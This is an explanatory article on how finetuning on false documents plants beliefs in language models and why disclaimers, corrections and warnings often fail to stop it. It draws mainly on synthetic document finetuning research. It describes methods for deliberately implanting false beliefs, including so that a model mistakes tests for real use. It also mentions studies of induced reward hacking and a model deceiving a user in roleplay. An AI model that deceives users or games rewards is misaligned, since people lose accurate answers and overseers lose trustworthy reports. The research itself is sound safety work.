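# False claims in finetuning data: why disclaimers, corrections and retractions can fail to change what a language model asserts

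## What a language model's belief is and how finetuning changes it

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and researchers adapt such models by finetuning them, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen documents. Real document collections contain false statements, which somebody has often already marked as false. These marks do not reliably prevent a finetuned model from asserting the false claims, and it can assert a claim even when every document containing it also included a warning.

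Suppose a company that services commercial ovens finetunes a model on twenty years of its technical bulletins so that its technicians can ask the model questions. The company has since withdrawn the advice in a few hundred of these bulletins, and each of those is now headed "withdrawn". One reads "Tighten the burner fitting to 60 newton metres", but the correct figure is 16. The company leaves the withdrawn bulletins in the training data because it expects the model to learn that their advice is wrong.

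Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Believe It or Not*. They finetuned a model on thousands of documents that presented a false claim as true. Each document began with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice made the model less likely to assert egregious falsehoods, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. A burner torque of 60 is plausible, though an ordinary archive would seldom repeat one wrong figure thousands of times.

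### Tokens, weights and the stages of training

A model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. For a training document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the adjustment lowers this sum over all positions t:

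L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. One term belongs to the "60" in the withdrawn bulletin. Training raises the probability of "60" after "Tighten the burner fitting to", and no term in the sum depends on whether 60 is correct. The heading matters only because the model is trained to predict its tokens and because it is part of the earlier text the model uses to predict "60". The result the company hopes for would therefore be a side effect, requiring the model to tie the number so closely to the heading that it doesn't produce the number when the heading is missing.

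Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Leading models have more than a trillion weights, and developers pretrain them on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Finetuning then turns the text predictor into an assistant, and often a second round adapts it to a customer's own purposes. Finetuning uses far less text. For example, the experiment by Slocum and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of false documents per claim, a millionth of a 20-trillion-token pretraining set.

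Full finetuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, saves memory by freezing the pretrained model and training a small number of added weights, as *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) describes. For a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. If d = 8,192 and r = 64, full finetuning adjusts about 67 million numbers in that matrix and LoRA about one million. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) reports that if a model has been trained to give a certain response to a trigger phrase, later LoRA training often leaves that response in place, while full finetuning is more likely to overwrite it.

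Even a small update can make a model assert false claims. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA with rank 64 for their main experiments, but rank 1 also worked if they trained on the documents ten times.

### Reading a text and training on it

The company could also leave the weights alone and paste the relevant bulletins into the prompt whenever a technician asks something. Researchers call the model's use of this material in-context learning. The heading "withdrawn" is in the prompt while the model produces its answer, and the bulletins stop influencing the model once they are removed from the prompt. After finetuning, by contrast, the bulletins have changed the weights but are not in the prompt when the technician asks a question.

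A language model can generalize better from facts in its prompt than from the same facts in finetuning data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description ("Daphne Barrington" before "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). They then gave the model the description and tested whether it preferred the right name to three wrong ones. With the entire dataset in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After finetuning on the dataset, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it kept choosing names that had come second in other training sentences. Finetuning worked better when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge,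 where it produced some correct reversals on its own. Adding the model's own inferences to the training text removed most of the remaining difference.

Finetuning can work better than in-context learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found this using artificial languages with exact grammars, when the test strings came from the same language as the training strings. Finetuning is very good at teaching a model the patterns in a text, but less reliable at teaching what follows from the text, such as that a figure in a withdrawn bulletin should not be used. Lampinen and colleagues did not test warnings, so their results are only suggestive here, but Slocum and colleagues observed this difference directly. When they showed models documents with a notice on top and asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised them as false.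 Training on the same documents still implanted the more plausible claims. A developer who puts a withdrawn bulletin in a prompt and sees the model reject its advice has therefore learned little about what finetuning on that bulletin will do.

In practice, a single answer can draw on both the prompt and the weights. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, point out that the prompt often identifies which stored knowledge is relevant, while the knowledge itself comes from the weights. The wording of a question can therefore determine whether the model states a claim it has stored. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained a small model on invented facts in the form "The capital of X is Y". The model completed that sentence correctly almost every time, but it produced none of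 the capitals when prompted with a list item, "Capital of X:". A second model, which had earlier been trained on other facts in five different phrasings, answered 97.7% of the list items after identical training on the new facts.

Commercial assistants are trained extensively to answer questions, so the gap is probably smaller in them. Still, if a technician asks once and does not get "60", the figure may still be in the weights.

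### What researchers mean by belief

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in defining belief by behaviour. A system has a belief to the extent that one can predict what it does by treating it as an agent with that belief. This definition does not require a sentence stored inside the model, and it implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. Philosophers disagree about how much more to claim. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs", while *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that on a wide range of accounts language agents, which are programs built around a language model, can have beliefs outright. The company with the ovens needs to know which figure its technicians will get and in which situations, and it can find that out without settling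 the dispute.

Whether the behavioural definition fits language models is something one can test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, took 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put 16 questions about every case to each model, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. From part of the answers they inferred one number z between 0 and 1, the supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision a the rule was

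logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z). The rule forces the chance of a "yes" to rise with z, so the number cannot encode arbitrary behaviour. For highly capable models the predictions put answers in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for strong models, at least in one-step decisions about an uncertain matter. Claims that finetuning had put into the weights were not part of the study.

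The word "belief" still needs care, because a model that produces the sentence "Tighten it to 60 newton metres" may just be repeating a text without treating it as true. Philosophers separate asserting a sentence, which commits the speaker to it, from reading it aloud, which does not. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models respect that difference. The models judged whether sentences of the form "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" make sense. Such a sentence sounds absurd as an assertion but normal from a pupil who reads the first half off a worksheet and then comments on it. The worksheet setting raised the share of "makes sense" verdicts by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned first and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points respectively. So models can tell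 repeating from asserting in a scene described to them. These results don't show which of the two a finetuned model is doing in its own answers, and a single answer is not enough to tell.

A model may also say something false because it is playing a role. Smith and colleagues studied a test scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the president asks whether the documents it is guarding are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, and described its own rigid posture and racing pulse as a novelist would describe a character's. The model almost always stopped such roleplay when told that it could. But when the researchers told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get it to give up the new identity. They interpreted this as a real change of belief within that conversation.

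Direct questions alone can fail to distinguish pretence from belief. In one comparison by Slocum and colleagues, a model told to pretend that a false claim was true scored well on direct questions about it, but its score dropped when the researchers also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

A model's belief in a claim shows most clearly when the model uses the claim in a task that never mentions it. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F, and then asked the model for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks were part of how they measured what they call belief depth, which has three criteria. Generality means the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks and reasoning. Robustness means the claim survives when the model examines its own answer or someone argues against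 it. The third criterion is that the model represents the claim internally much as it represents things it learned in pretraining.

A model can meet one criterion for belief and fail another. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, made models use a false claim in related tasks, but they often dropped it when challenged. They mostly kept claims learned through synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. Even after SDF, one model applied an inverse cube law of gravity when solving physics problems but correctly identified the same law as an error when asked to criticise a text.

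This unevenness is the reason to report a belief rate, the share of test answers that follow the claim, instead of a plain yes or no. The rate has to come from many separate runs. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the final probabilities depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to start with.

### Labels, and changes that leave no trace

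The heading "withdrawn" is a disclaimer, which is text attached to a document to mark its content as false or unreliable. A disclaimer usually appears at the top or bottom. It leaves the false sentences unchanged and doesn't give the correct information. A correction supplies the true version, either by replacing the false sentence, which removes 60 from the training text, or by appearing beside it ("60 is wrong, use 16"), in which case the model trains on both figures.

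A retraction is a publisher's formal withdrawal of a published paper. The notice may be on a separate page, while copies of the paper that others made earlier circulate without it. A source tag is a short marker of a document's origin or reliability, such as a code for "field bulletin, unreviewed" at the start of a file. It doesn't refer to any particular claim. A model can't interpret an invented code until training associates the code with something.

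Position matters partly because developers often cut documents into pieces before training. Lampinen and colleagues found that on some of their datasets a model learned much better when every sentence was a separate training example. If the withdrawn bulletin were split this way, its heading and the torque figure would be separate examples with nothing connecting them.

When the finetuned model then tells a technician "60 newton metres", nothing in the answer shows that its source carried a warning. The model could have preserved the warning by answering, "An old bulletin gave 60, but the company withdrew it." A model can also omit a claim's origin entirely, as published transcripts from Slocum and colleagues show. The researchers had trained a model on an invented discovery that traders unconsciously place orders at price levels derived from the Fibonacci numbers. When asked to improve a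 trading algorithm, the model built the discovery into its code and cited the 2018 research of a Dr. Elena Marconi, who does not exist. The training documents carried no disclaimer for the model to repeat. Its answer also gave no indication that the research came from those documents.

Another model, given the false discovery in its system prompt, proposed much the same plan and cited the same research. Anyone who read that prompt could find the source of the claim. The finetuned model's prompt contained only the task, so an investigator would need the training documents to trace the claim.

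## How training documents make a model assert a false claim

Another language model wrote the documents in which Dr. Elena Marconi makes her discovery. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 such documents for each false claim they tested, using a pipeline adapted from *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, which Rowan Wang and colleagues published in April 2025. Safety researchers may want a model to hold false beliefs so that they can observe how it behaves when it mistakes a test for real use, or try to obscure its knowledge of a dangerous subject with harmless errors. They have therefore tuned the method to be effective, and its results show how far training documents can change a model under favourable conditions.

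### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the description for the cake claim, professional bakers preheat their ovens to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. The description can settle questions that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still have the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. Settling them in advance helps keep thousands of separate documents from contradicting one another.

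A language model then lists kinds of document that could exist in that world, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. For each kind, it comes up with specific documents, which for the cake claim might include a trade magazine's interview with a hotel pastry chef. The model writes each document, critiques the draft and revises it. The finished documents average about 500 tokens, roughly a page. A full set for one claim cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, and about $16 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano.

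Slocum and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta that already worked as an assistant, on a mix of the 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put the same short marker in front of every synthetic document and left its tokens out of the training loss. With this technique, called loss masking, the model processed the marker but did not learn to produce it.

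Without the web pages and the marker, the finetuned models raised their new claim in answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval might mention Relyvrio to someone who had asked about careers in healthcare policy. When every synthetic document follows the marker, the model learns to bring the subject up after the marker, which users never type. It can still use the claim to answer relevant questions.

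### The 24 claims and how the researchers scored them

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 false claims and grouped them by how strongly each conflicted with what the model had already learned. The cutoff in the table is the date a model's pretraining data ends.

| Group | Claims | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |
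| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Contradicts reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad government failed in December 2024 | None |

A claim's plausibility here depends on the model's pretraining data. The claim about baking cakes at 450°F counts as egregious, along with claims that honeybees can break the sound barrier and that Western intelligence agencies faked the Berlin Wall. Someone who never bakes would find 450°F far more reasonable than a fake Berlin Wall, but Llama's pretraining data must have contained many cake recipes that contradict it. The withdrawn torque of 60 newton metres would conflict with almost nothing in the pretraining data, since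 few public texts give the right figure for one company's burner fitting.

The researchers compared SDF with two ways of changing what a model says that take less compute. One was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for each claim. The other was mechanistic editing, which alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer after a phrase like "the optimal temperature for cake baking".

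Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, compared each answer with a true account and a false account and decided which one it fitted. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers before calculating a belief rate, which makes the rates for events after the cutoff harder to interpret. The finetuned model declined to answer about 20% of the open questions on these events and the original model about 50%, and the rates cover only the remaining answers. Even the original model's answers on these events often fitted the false account, because the researchers had picked surprising events and a world in which they never happened seemed more likely.

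### How 450°F gets into oven code

The cake claim can appear densely within a single training text. In one published example, from a side experiment that used conversations instead of documents, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for sources on baking temperatures. The assistant replies that professional bakers universally accept 450°F, says that the heat produces a dark crust and an even rise within 45 minutes, and names a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*, as an authority.

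Training on this text raises the probability of "450" and of sentences that use the heat to explain the crust, the baking time and what apprentices should learn. Other documents connect the number to other subjects. When someone later asks the finetuned model to program a smart oven, the code needs a temperature for cakes, and 450 is now the most likely number. The false temperature can also indirectly change an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, even if nobody asks about cakes, because the budget depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. The judge counted such an estimate as following the claim only if it contained a specific false detail, so an answer about oven costs that gave no temperature was ambiguous.

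Mechanistic editing mostly failed to produce such indirect use across the 24 claims, unlike SDF and prompting. In practical tasks such as writing code, the finetuned models followed the false claims at high rates in every group except the egregious one. The cake claim belongs to that group, the hardest, so its transcripts show what can happen there but may not be typical. The gravity claim even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

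Variety in the documents explains much of this reach. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. With the least variety, the model trained only on paraphrases of the original description. That was enough for direct questions, where more variety made little difference, but more variety helped a great deal in the indirect tasks. Apparently a model can learn to repeat a statement from thousands of rewordings, but learns to use it from documents that place it in many different situations.

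Training documents can change how a model behaves as well as how it answers factual questions. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) describes preliminary experiments with texts about whether Anthropic's Claude models reward hack, meaning that they exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The texts discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it, and training on them could make a model reward hack more or less often. Anthropic has also used documents to improve behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on texts about the principles the company sets for Claude helped to reduce misbehaviour in experiments with older models.

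### What happens when someone objects

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. They then told the model in its system prompt that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model still answered that, according to verified information, the amendment had passed. A model given the false story only in its prompt gave the correct result under the same instruction. Across all the claims, the instruction only slightly lowered the finetuned models' belief rate.

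The researchers also showed the finetuned model its own answer, said that a different model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The model raised a minor objection about the status of a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. The finetuned models mostly kept asserting it and often tried to persuade Claude. In the published Kansas debate, Claude attacked the story's logic, asking for instance how such a narrow margin could have such immediate legal effects. The model conceded that the matter was complex but stood by the result. Claude never cited the actual vote, so the debate tests whether a model can defend a coherent story against doubts, which is easier than defending it against evidence.

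Evidence had much more effect. When the researchers simulated a web search that returned the full true account, the belief rate fell substantially. They then gave the original model a search result with the false account. For most kinds of claim, it followed the false account about as readily as the finetuned models had followed the true one. So the finetuned models changed their answers because models in general defer to an authoritative document in the prompt, not because the account was true. This deference is still useful to the company with the ovens. If its software includes the current bulletin in the prompt with every question, the model will probably answer 16, but the 60 remains in the weights for any question sent without the bulletin.

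Making a model reason for longer did not consistently lower the belief rate. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model that reasons before it answers. They asked it for up to 30 steps of reasoning, told it to think for anything from five seconds to a working day, and forced it to use fixed numbers of tokens. In one transcript, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F after nearly 1,000 tokens. Models switched between the true and false claims during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, which is short by current standards, because the model had begun to repeat itself. They suggest that future training could teach models to question what they believe.

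Belief rates stayed level or rose with model size in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. OpenAI's interface did not allow training on plain documents, so the researchers finetuned the GPT-4.1 models on conversations, and the largest of them adopted the false claims most strongly. All the documents were in English, but the models gave the same false answers when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference either.

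More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared training a model on a claim with putting the claim in its prompt, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained 25 copies of the small model Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. Their belief rate counts an answer only if it agrees with the claim and never names the prompt as the source. The original model scored close to zero with a claim in its prompt, because when it agreed with the claim, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

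In another experiment, researchers tried to train a model to believe anything written in a special field of its prompt. The training documents covered thousands of different claims, and each document came after its own claim in that field. On simple questions about claims outside the training data, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. This model also invented supporting details and dismissed the true account as outdated. But training on thousands of documents about one claim still produces the firmest belief. The model trained on many claims backed down more often than the single-claim models when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

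Smith and colleagues caution that a model might also be playing a role after SDF, or might hold the claim only in some contexts. They expect this to depend more on the content of a belief than on how the model acquired it, and recommend checking each claim separately. The behavioural tests make simple pretence unlikely for the more plausible claims. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, a model instructed to pretend dropped the false claim much more often than the finetuned models did.

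### What the documents need

How realistic the documents look matters surprisingly little. Slocum and colleagues began with a deliberately poor set of documents, which contradicted the description in places, mentioned the claim only vaguely and contained leftovers such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude repair one kind of flaw at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each improved the results substantially, while making the documents look more authentic did much less. When asked, the original Llama model rated the documents for most claims as obviously synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones had no strong effect.

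Documents with a fictional setting worked somewhat better than plain explanatory text of the same token length. Revising the documents once strengthened the model's belief in the claim, but revising them a second time added nothing and may have weakened it slightly.

The researchers trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents to find out how many it takes to instill a false claim. Models typically began to follow the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, direct questions already showed high belief in the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

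Repeating documents can partly replace adding new ones. With the amount of training held constant, 2,000 documents repeated 20 times worked about as well for the more plausible claims as 40,000 different ones. For an egregious claim, that developers commonly write "ignore below" in their code and reviewers then skip what follows, using the repeated documents instead lowered the belief rate on open questions from 80% to 50%. These figures come from one training recipe with documents of about 500 tokens, and do not establish a safe number of false documents in other data.

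The best predictor of whether training succeeded was how plausible the model found the claim beforehand. Slocum and colleagues measured this in two ways. They asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) to 10 (true), but these ratings predicted the results only weakly. They also gave it questions with one true and one false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false option as a share of the total for both. An S-shaped curve fitted to the average logarithm of this share explained about 60% of the variation in belief rates between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6), though the figure is approximate because there were only 24 claims. A developer could run this check with little compute before any finetuning. If the original model has no clear preference between 16 and 60 newton metres, it has little prior knowledge to keep it from adopting the wrong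 figure.

### Claims that stay brittle, and a side effect

Claims that contradict basic knowledge can enter a model's answers without displacing what it knew before. The gravity model, for example, could still find the error in somebody else's text. In another test, researchers showed models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. For the egregious claims, neither SDF nor prompting made models choose the false account at a high rate. The researchers could also distinguish most of these claims from genuine knowledge using internal measurements. A model may therefore use an egregious claim as long as nothing in the conversation prompts it to compare the claim with the truth.

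The model's other knowledge gives some protection against absurd claims, which a human reviewer would probably catch anyway. It gives little protection against a wrong part number, an outdated dose or a misreported vote result, because little else the model knows supports the true version.

SDF can also damage a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, even when they have nothing to do with the claim. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented mineral called orrenite. Models trained on documents about a single false claim lost much of the original model's ability to tell the difference. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change by more than the margin of noise, so a company that ran only such tests after finetuning would not notice the damage.

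### Why a few articles usually teach so little

Many developers have the opposite problem, in which a model finetuned on true facts fails to learn them. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, trained Gemini 1.5 Pro 40 times over on 259 Wikipedia articles about the weather and sport of 2024, which the model could not have known about. The model then correctly answered only 11% of questions about those events. The same kind of finetuning taught models to write in a given tone so well that a grader matched 96.3% of the responses to the right tone.

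Zhao and colleagues ran nearly 4,000 experiments, varying the number and type of facts, the format of the training text and the test. Questions with answers were generally the best training format, and encyclopedia-style articles were among the worst. Models trained on questions and answers were even better at filling gaps in articles than models trained on articles. Numbers were harder to teach than other facts. The models usually gave a wrong figure of the right order of magnitude, such as 912 donors to a campaign that had 578. They were also poor at using new facts in a chain of reasoning, even facts they could state when asked directly. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, although the training data grew in proportion.

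These results look hard to reconcile with a model that learns 450°F from synthetic articles and then uses it in a maintenance budget. The amount of text is a better explanation for the difference than conflict with earlier knowledge. Zhao and colleagues allowed about 10,000 characters per fact, or 2,500 tokens, while Slocum and colleagues used 20 million tokens per claim, 8,000 times as much. The ratio stays above 1,000 even if the butter, the vanilla and the other details of the cake claim are counted separately. Zhao and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same articles, but repetition doesn't add the variety that a larger set of articles can provide. Conflict with earlier knowledge cannot be the reason, since they avoided such conflicts, which should have made their facts easier to learn.

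The texts were also very different. One training article by Zhao and colleagues gives figures for the valleys where a shrub grows, the pores on its leaves and its yearly seeds in a few sentences, without explaining any of them. The synthetic documents repeat one claim and give reasons for it. Zhao and colleagues also tested for the exact fact, whereas the judge in the SDF experiments only had to decide which of two accounts an answer fitted better. Zhao and colleagues expect finetuning on far larger datasets to follow different trends, and SDF is much closer to that situation.

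Slocum and colleagues did not find the same advantage for conversations over documents. Their synthetic conversations worked as well as documents when the model trained on both the user's and the assistant's words, but less well when they followed the standard practice of masking the user's words. Format may matter much less once a model trains on millions of tokens about a single claim.

The oven company's situation is closer to the conditions Zhao and colleagues studied. Its few hundred withdrawn bulletins contain many different pieces of bad advice, and the figure of 60 may occur in only one or two of them. A model trained on the bulletins as they stand might give some two-digit number other than 60 or 16. A developer who wants better results will follow Zhao and colleagues' advice and convert the archive into questions and answers before training. If the conversion keeps only the technical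 content, the withdrawn bulletin becomes "What torque does the burner fitting need? 60 newton metres", which drops the heading and puts the false figure in the most effective format.

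## What a disclaimer does when it is part of the training text

A careful developer could keep the heading during the conversion, or write a stronger one. Whether that would help depends on what a model learns from a warning in its training text. Slocum and colleagues ran one set of experiments on this to find out whether SDF would still work on more capable models, which might detect that their training documents were false and ignore them. They simulated this by making the falsity obvious.

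### Warnings in documents and conversations

The simplest warning was the one-sentence notice described earlier, placed at the top of every document. A longer version added a summary of the false story and identified which parts were untrue. For example, a document about cakes would identify 450°F as a false temperature before recommending it. Both warnings lowered belief in the egregious claims but made little or no difference to belief in the more plausible ones, even though the longer warning identified the exact errors.

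The researchers also tried to make the warning harder to overlook by opening some documents with "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". Belief in the more plausible claims stayed as high as before.

The next experiment put the warning in conversations, in case models are more critical of those than of articles. In these synthetic chats, the assistant asserted the claim, and the warning came at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. The model was trained on both speakers' messages. A warning in the user's message worked slightly better than one in the reply, but both helped only with egregious claims.

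None of these tests covers a claim that appears only once or twice, as in an ordinary archive. A warning might work better in that case, or it might work worse because the model would have fewer chances to connect the warning with the claim.

### The model could tell that the documents were false

The model could recognise these documents as false when asked, but it still learned their claims during training. The researchers see two possible explanations. The model may not use this ability during training, or it may detect that the content is false and learn it anyway. Their results fit both. A training step does not prompt the model to judge whether a document is true, and the change to the weights would not depend on that judgment even if it did.

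The warnings may also have added little information. For many claims, the original Llama model rated documents without a warning nearly as synthetic as documents labeled as synthetic in their text.

After finetuning on a false claim, a model rated the documents about that claim as more realistic than the original model had. The models trained on false claims about the Kansas vote and the drug Relyvrio even rated their documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. These ratings concern whether a machine wrote the text, not whether it is true. Even so, a developer who wants a model to help find suspect documents should ask it before finetuning.

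Giving models general information about synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did not reduce their belief in the false claims either. Before implanting the claims, the researchers trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of the post in which Rowan Wang and colleagues had described the method. For other models, they put the post in the system prompt after the finetuning. A model that has learned that developers sometimes plant falsehoods still has to work out which of its own beliefs were planted, and the post contained nothing to help it do that.

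### Training a model to pretend

One change did prevent the model from adopting the claims, including the plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on chats with a system prompt that gave the whole false account, labelled it as false in capital letters, and instructed the model to pretend it was true while talking to the user. The assistant's replies in these chats followed the false account. After training, the researchers removed the system prompt and tested the model with their usual questions.

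The same kind of instruction worked only partly when placed at the top of documents. It fully prevented belief in the egregious claims and made models much less likely to choose the false account over the true one when given both. But some belief in the other claims remained.

The researchers explain the result in terms of role-play. A model that has learned to act as an assistant can also play other characters, and it can say false things in character without changing what it says otherwise. They suggest that if an instruction in a training chat puts the model in a role, training mostly changes the part of the model that handles roles, which has little influence once the instruction is gone. A warning on its own leaves the model in its normal truthful character, so training changes what that character asserts. They also suggest that models may be less critical of text that looks like pretraining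 data, which would explain why the instruction worked better in chats than in documents.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the model's answers and did not find such a part inside the model. The two sets of chats also differed in two other ways, either of which could have contributed to the result. Those with only a warning had it in the user's or the assistant's turn, while those with the instruction to pretend had it in the system prompt, together with the full false account.

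### Why the training objective allows a model to ignore a warning

Training lowers the sum of −log p(token | earlier tokens), and a warning affects the prediction of a false figure only as part of the earlier tokens. A model can therefore reach a low loss on the withdrawn burner bulletin by learning to give the figure only when the heading is present, or by learning to give it always. The numbers in this table are invented, and the loss uses natural logarithms.

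| Model | Probability of "60" after the heading | Probability of "60" without the heading | Loss on "60" in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 5% | 3.00 |
| Asserts 60 only after the heading | 90% | 5% | 0.11 |
| Asserts 60 always | 90% | 90% | 0.11 |

Both trained models have the same training loss. They differ only in the third column of the table, which no training text tests, because the wrong figure always appears with its heading and no other bulletin gives the right one. A technician's question does test that column. The company wants the model in the second row but could get the one in the third, and it couldn't tell from the training loss which one it had.

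Training on an unmarked bulletin with the correct figure would change this. A model that gives "60" a probability of 90% without the heading can give "16" at most 10%, so its loss on the correct figure would be at least 2.30. A model that had learned to give the wrong figure only under the heading could give "16" a probability of 90% in the unmarked bulletin, for a loss of 0.11.

The equal losses don't explain why a model would end up always asserting the claim. One likely reason is that the technician's question and the withdrawn bulletin are so similar. Both mention a burner fitting, a torque and newton metres, so a change to the weights that makes "60" more probable in one will tend to make it more probable in the other. To prevent that, the model would have to learn not to give the figure when the heading is missing, and nothing in the training text trains it to do so.

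The same reasoning could explain why warnings helped with egregious claims. The original Llama model very confidently gives 350°F for cakes. Training it to assert 450°F everywhere means overcoming that confidence, while training it to assert 450°F only in documents with an unusual warning requires a smaller change. The model has no confident answer to overcome for the torque of a burner fitting.

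Another result from Slocum and colleagues fits this account. When they kept the marker in front of the synthetic documents but left out the ordinary web pages, models raised the claim more often in unrelated conversations. The web pages have no marker and deal with other subjects, so a model that brought up Relyvrio everywhere would predict them badly. Training on them therefore discourages the model from raising the subject without the marker. But few web pages contain the true version of the claim, so training on them does little to discourage the model from asserting the false version when a user asks about it.

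The position of the warning also matters, because a warning at the bottom of a page comes too late to affect how the model predicts the false sentence above it. Training on that page directly raises the probability of the claim when no warning precedes it. At best, the model also learns to add the warning after the claim, which would be useful if its answer were long enough to include it. Slocum and colleagues placed their document warnings at the top, the more favourable position.

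This argument fits the results but does not prove that the models failed for this reason. The training text permits both outcomes, and the argument doesn't let us predict which one a real model will reach. In the pretend experiment, too, every training chat contained the instruction, and the chats never showed the model what to answer without it. Based on the loss alone, the model could have learned to always assert the claim, but it learned to assert it only when given the instruction.

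### What the model already does under an instruction

The difference may come from how the original model behaves when it reads the added text. Evidence for this comes from inoculation prompting, which is used when training data teaches something useful together with something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

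Two research groups introduced the technique at the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an instruction in the training examples, the model learned to do both. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals.

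They think the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising. The original model already gives Spanish words a high probability after such an instruction, so changing the weights can improve its predictions only slightly. The capital letters are still surprising, so the model learns to use them in general.

The other group put this into a formula. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, compare the strength of a behaviour B in normal use, without the instruction, before and after training:

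B(after) − B(before) = k · (B(target) − B(instructed))

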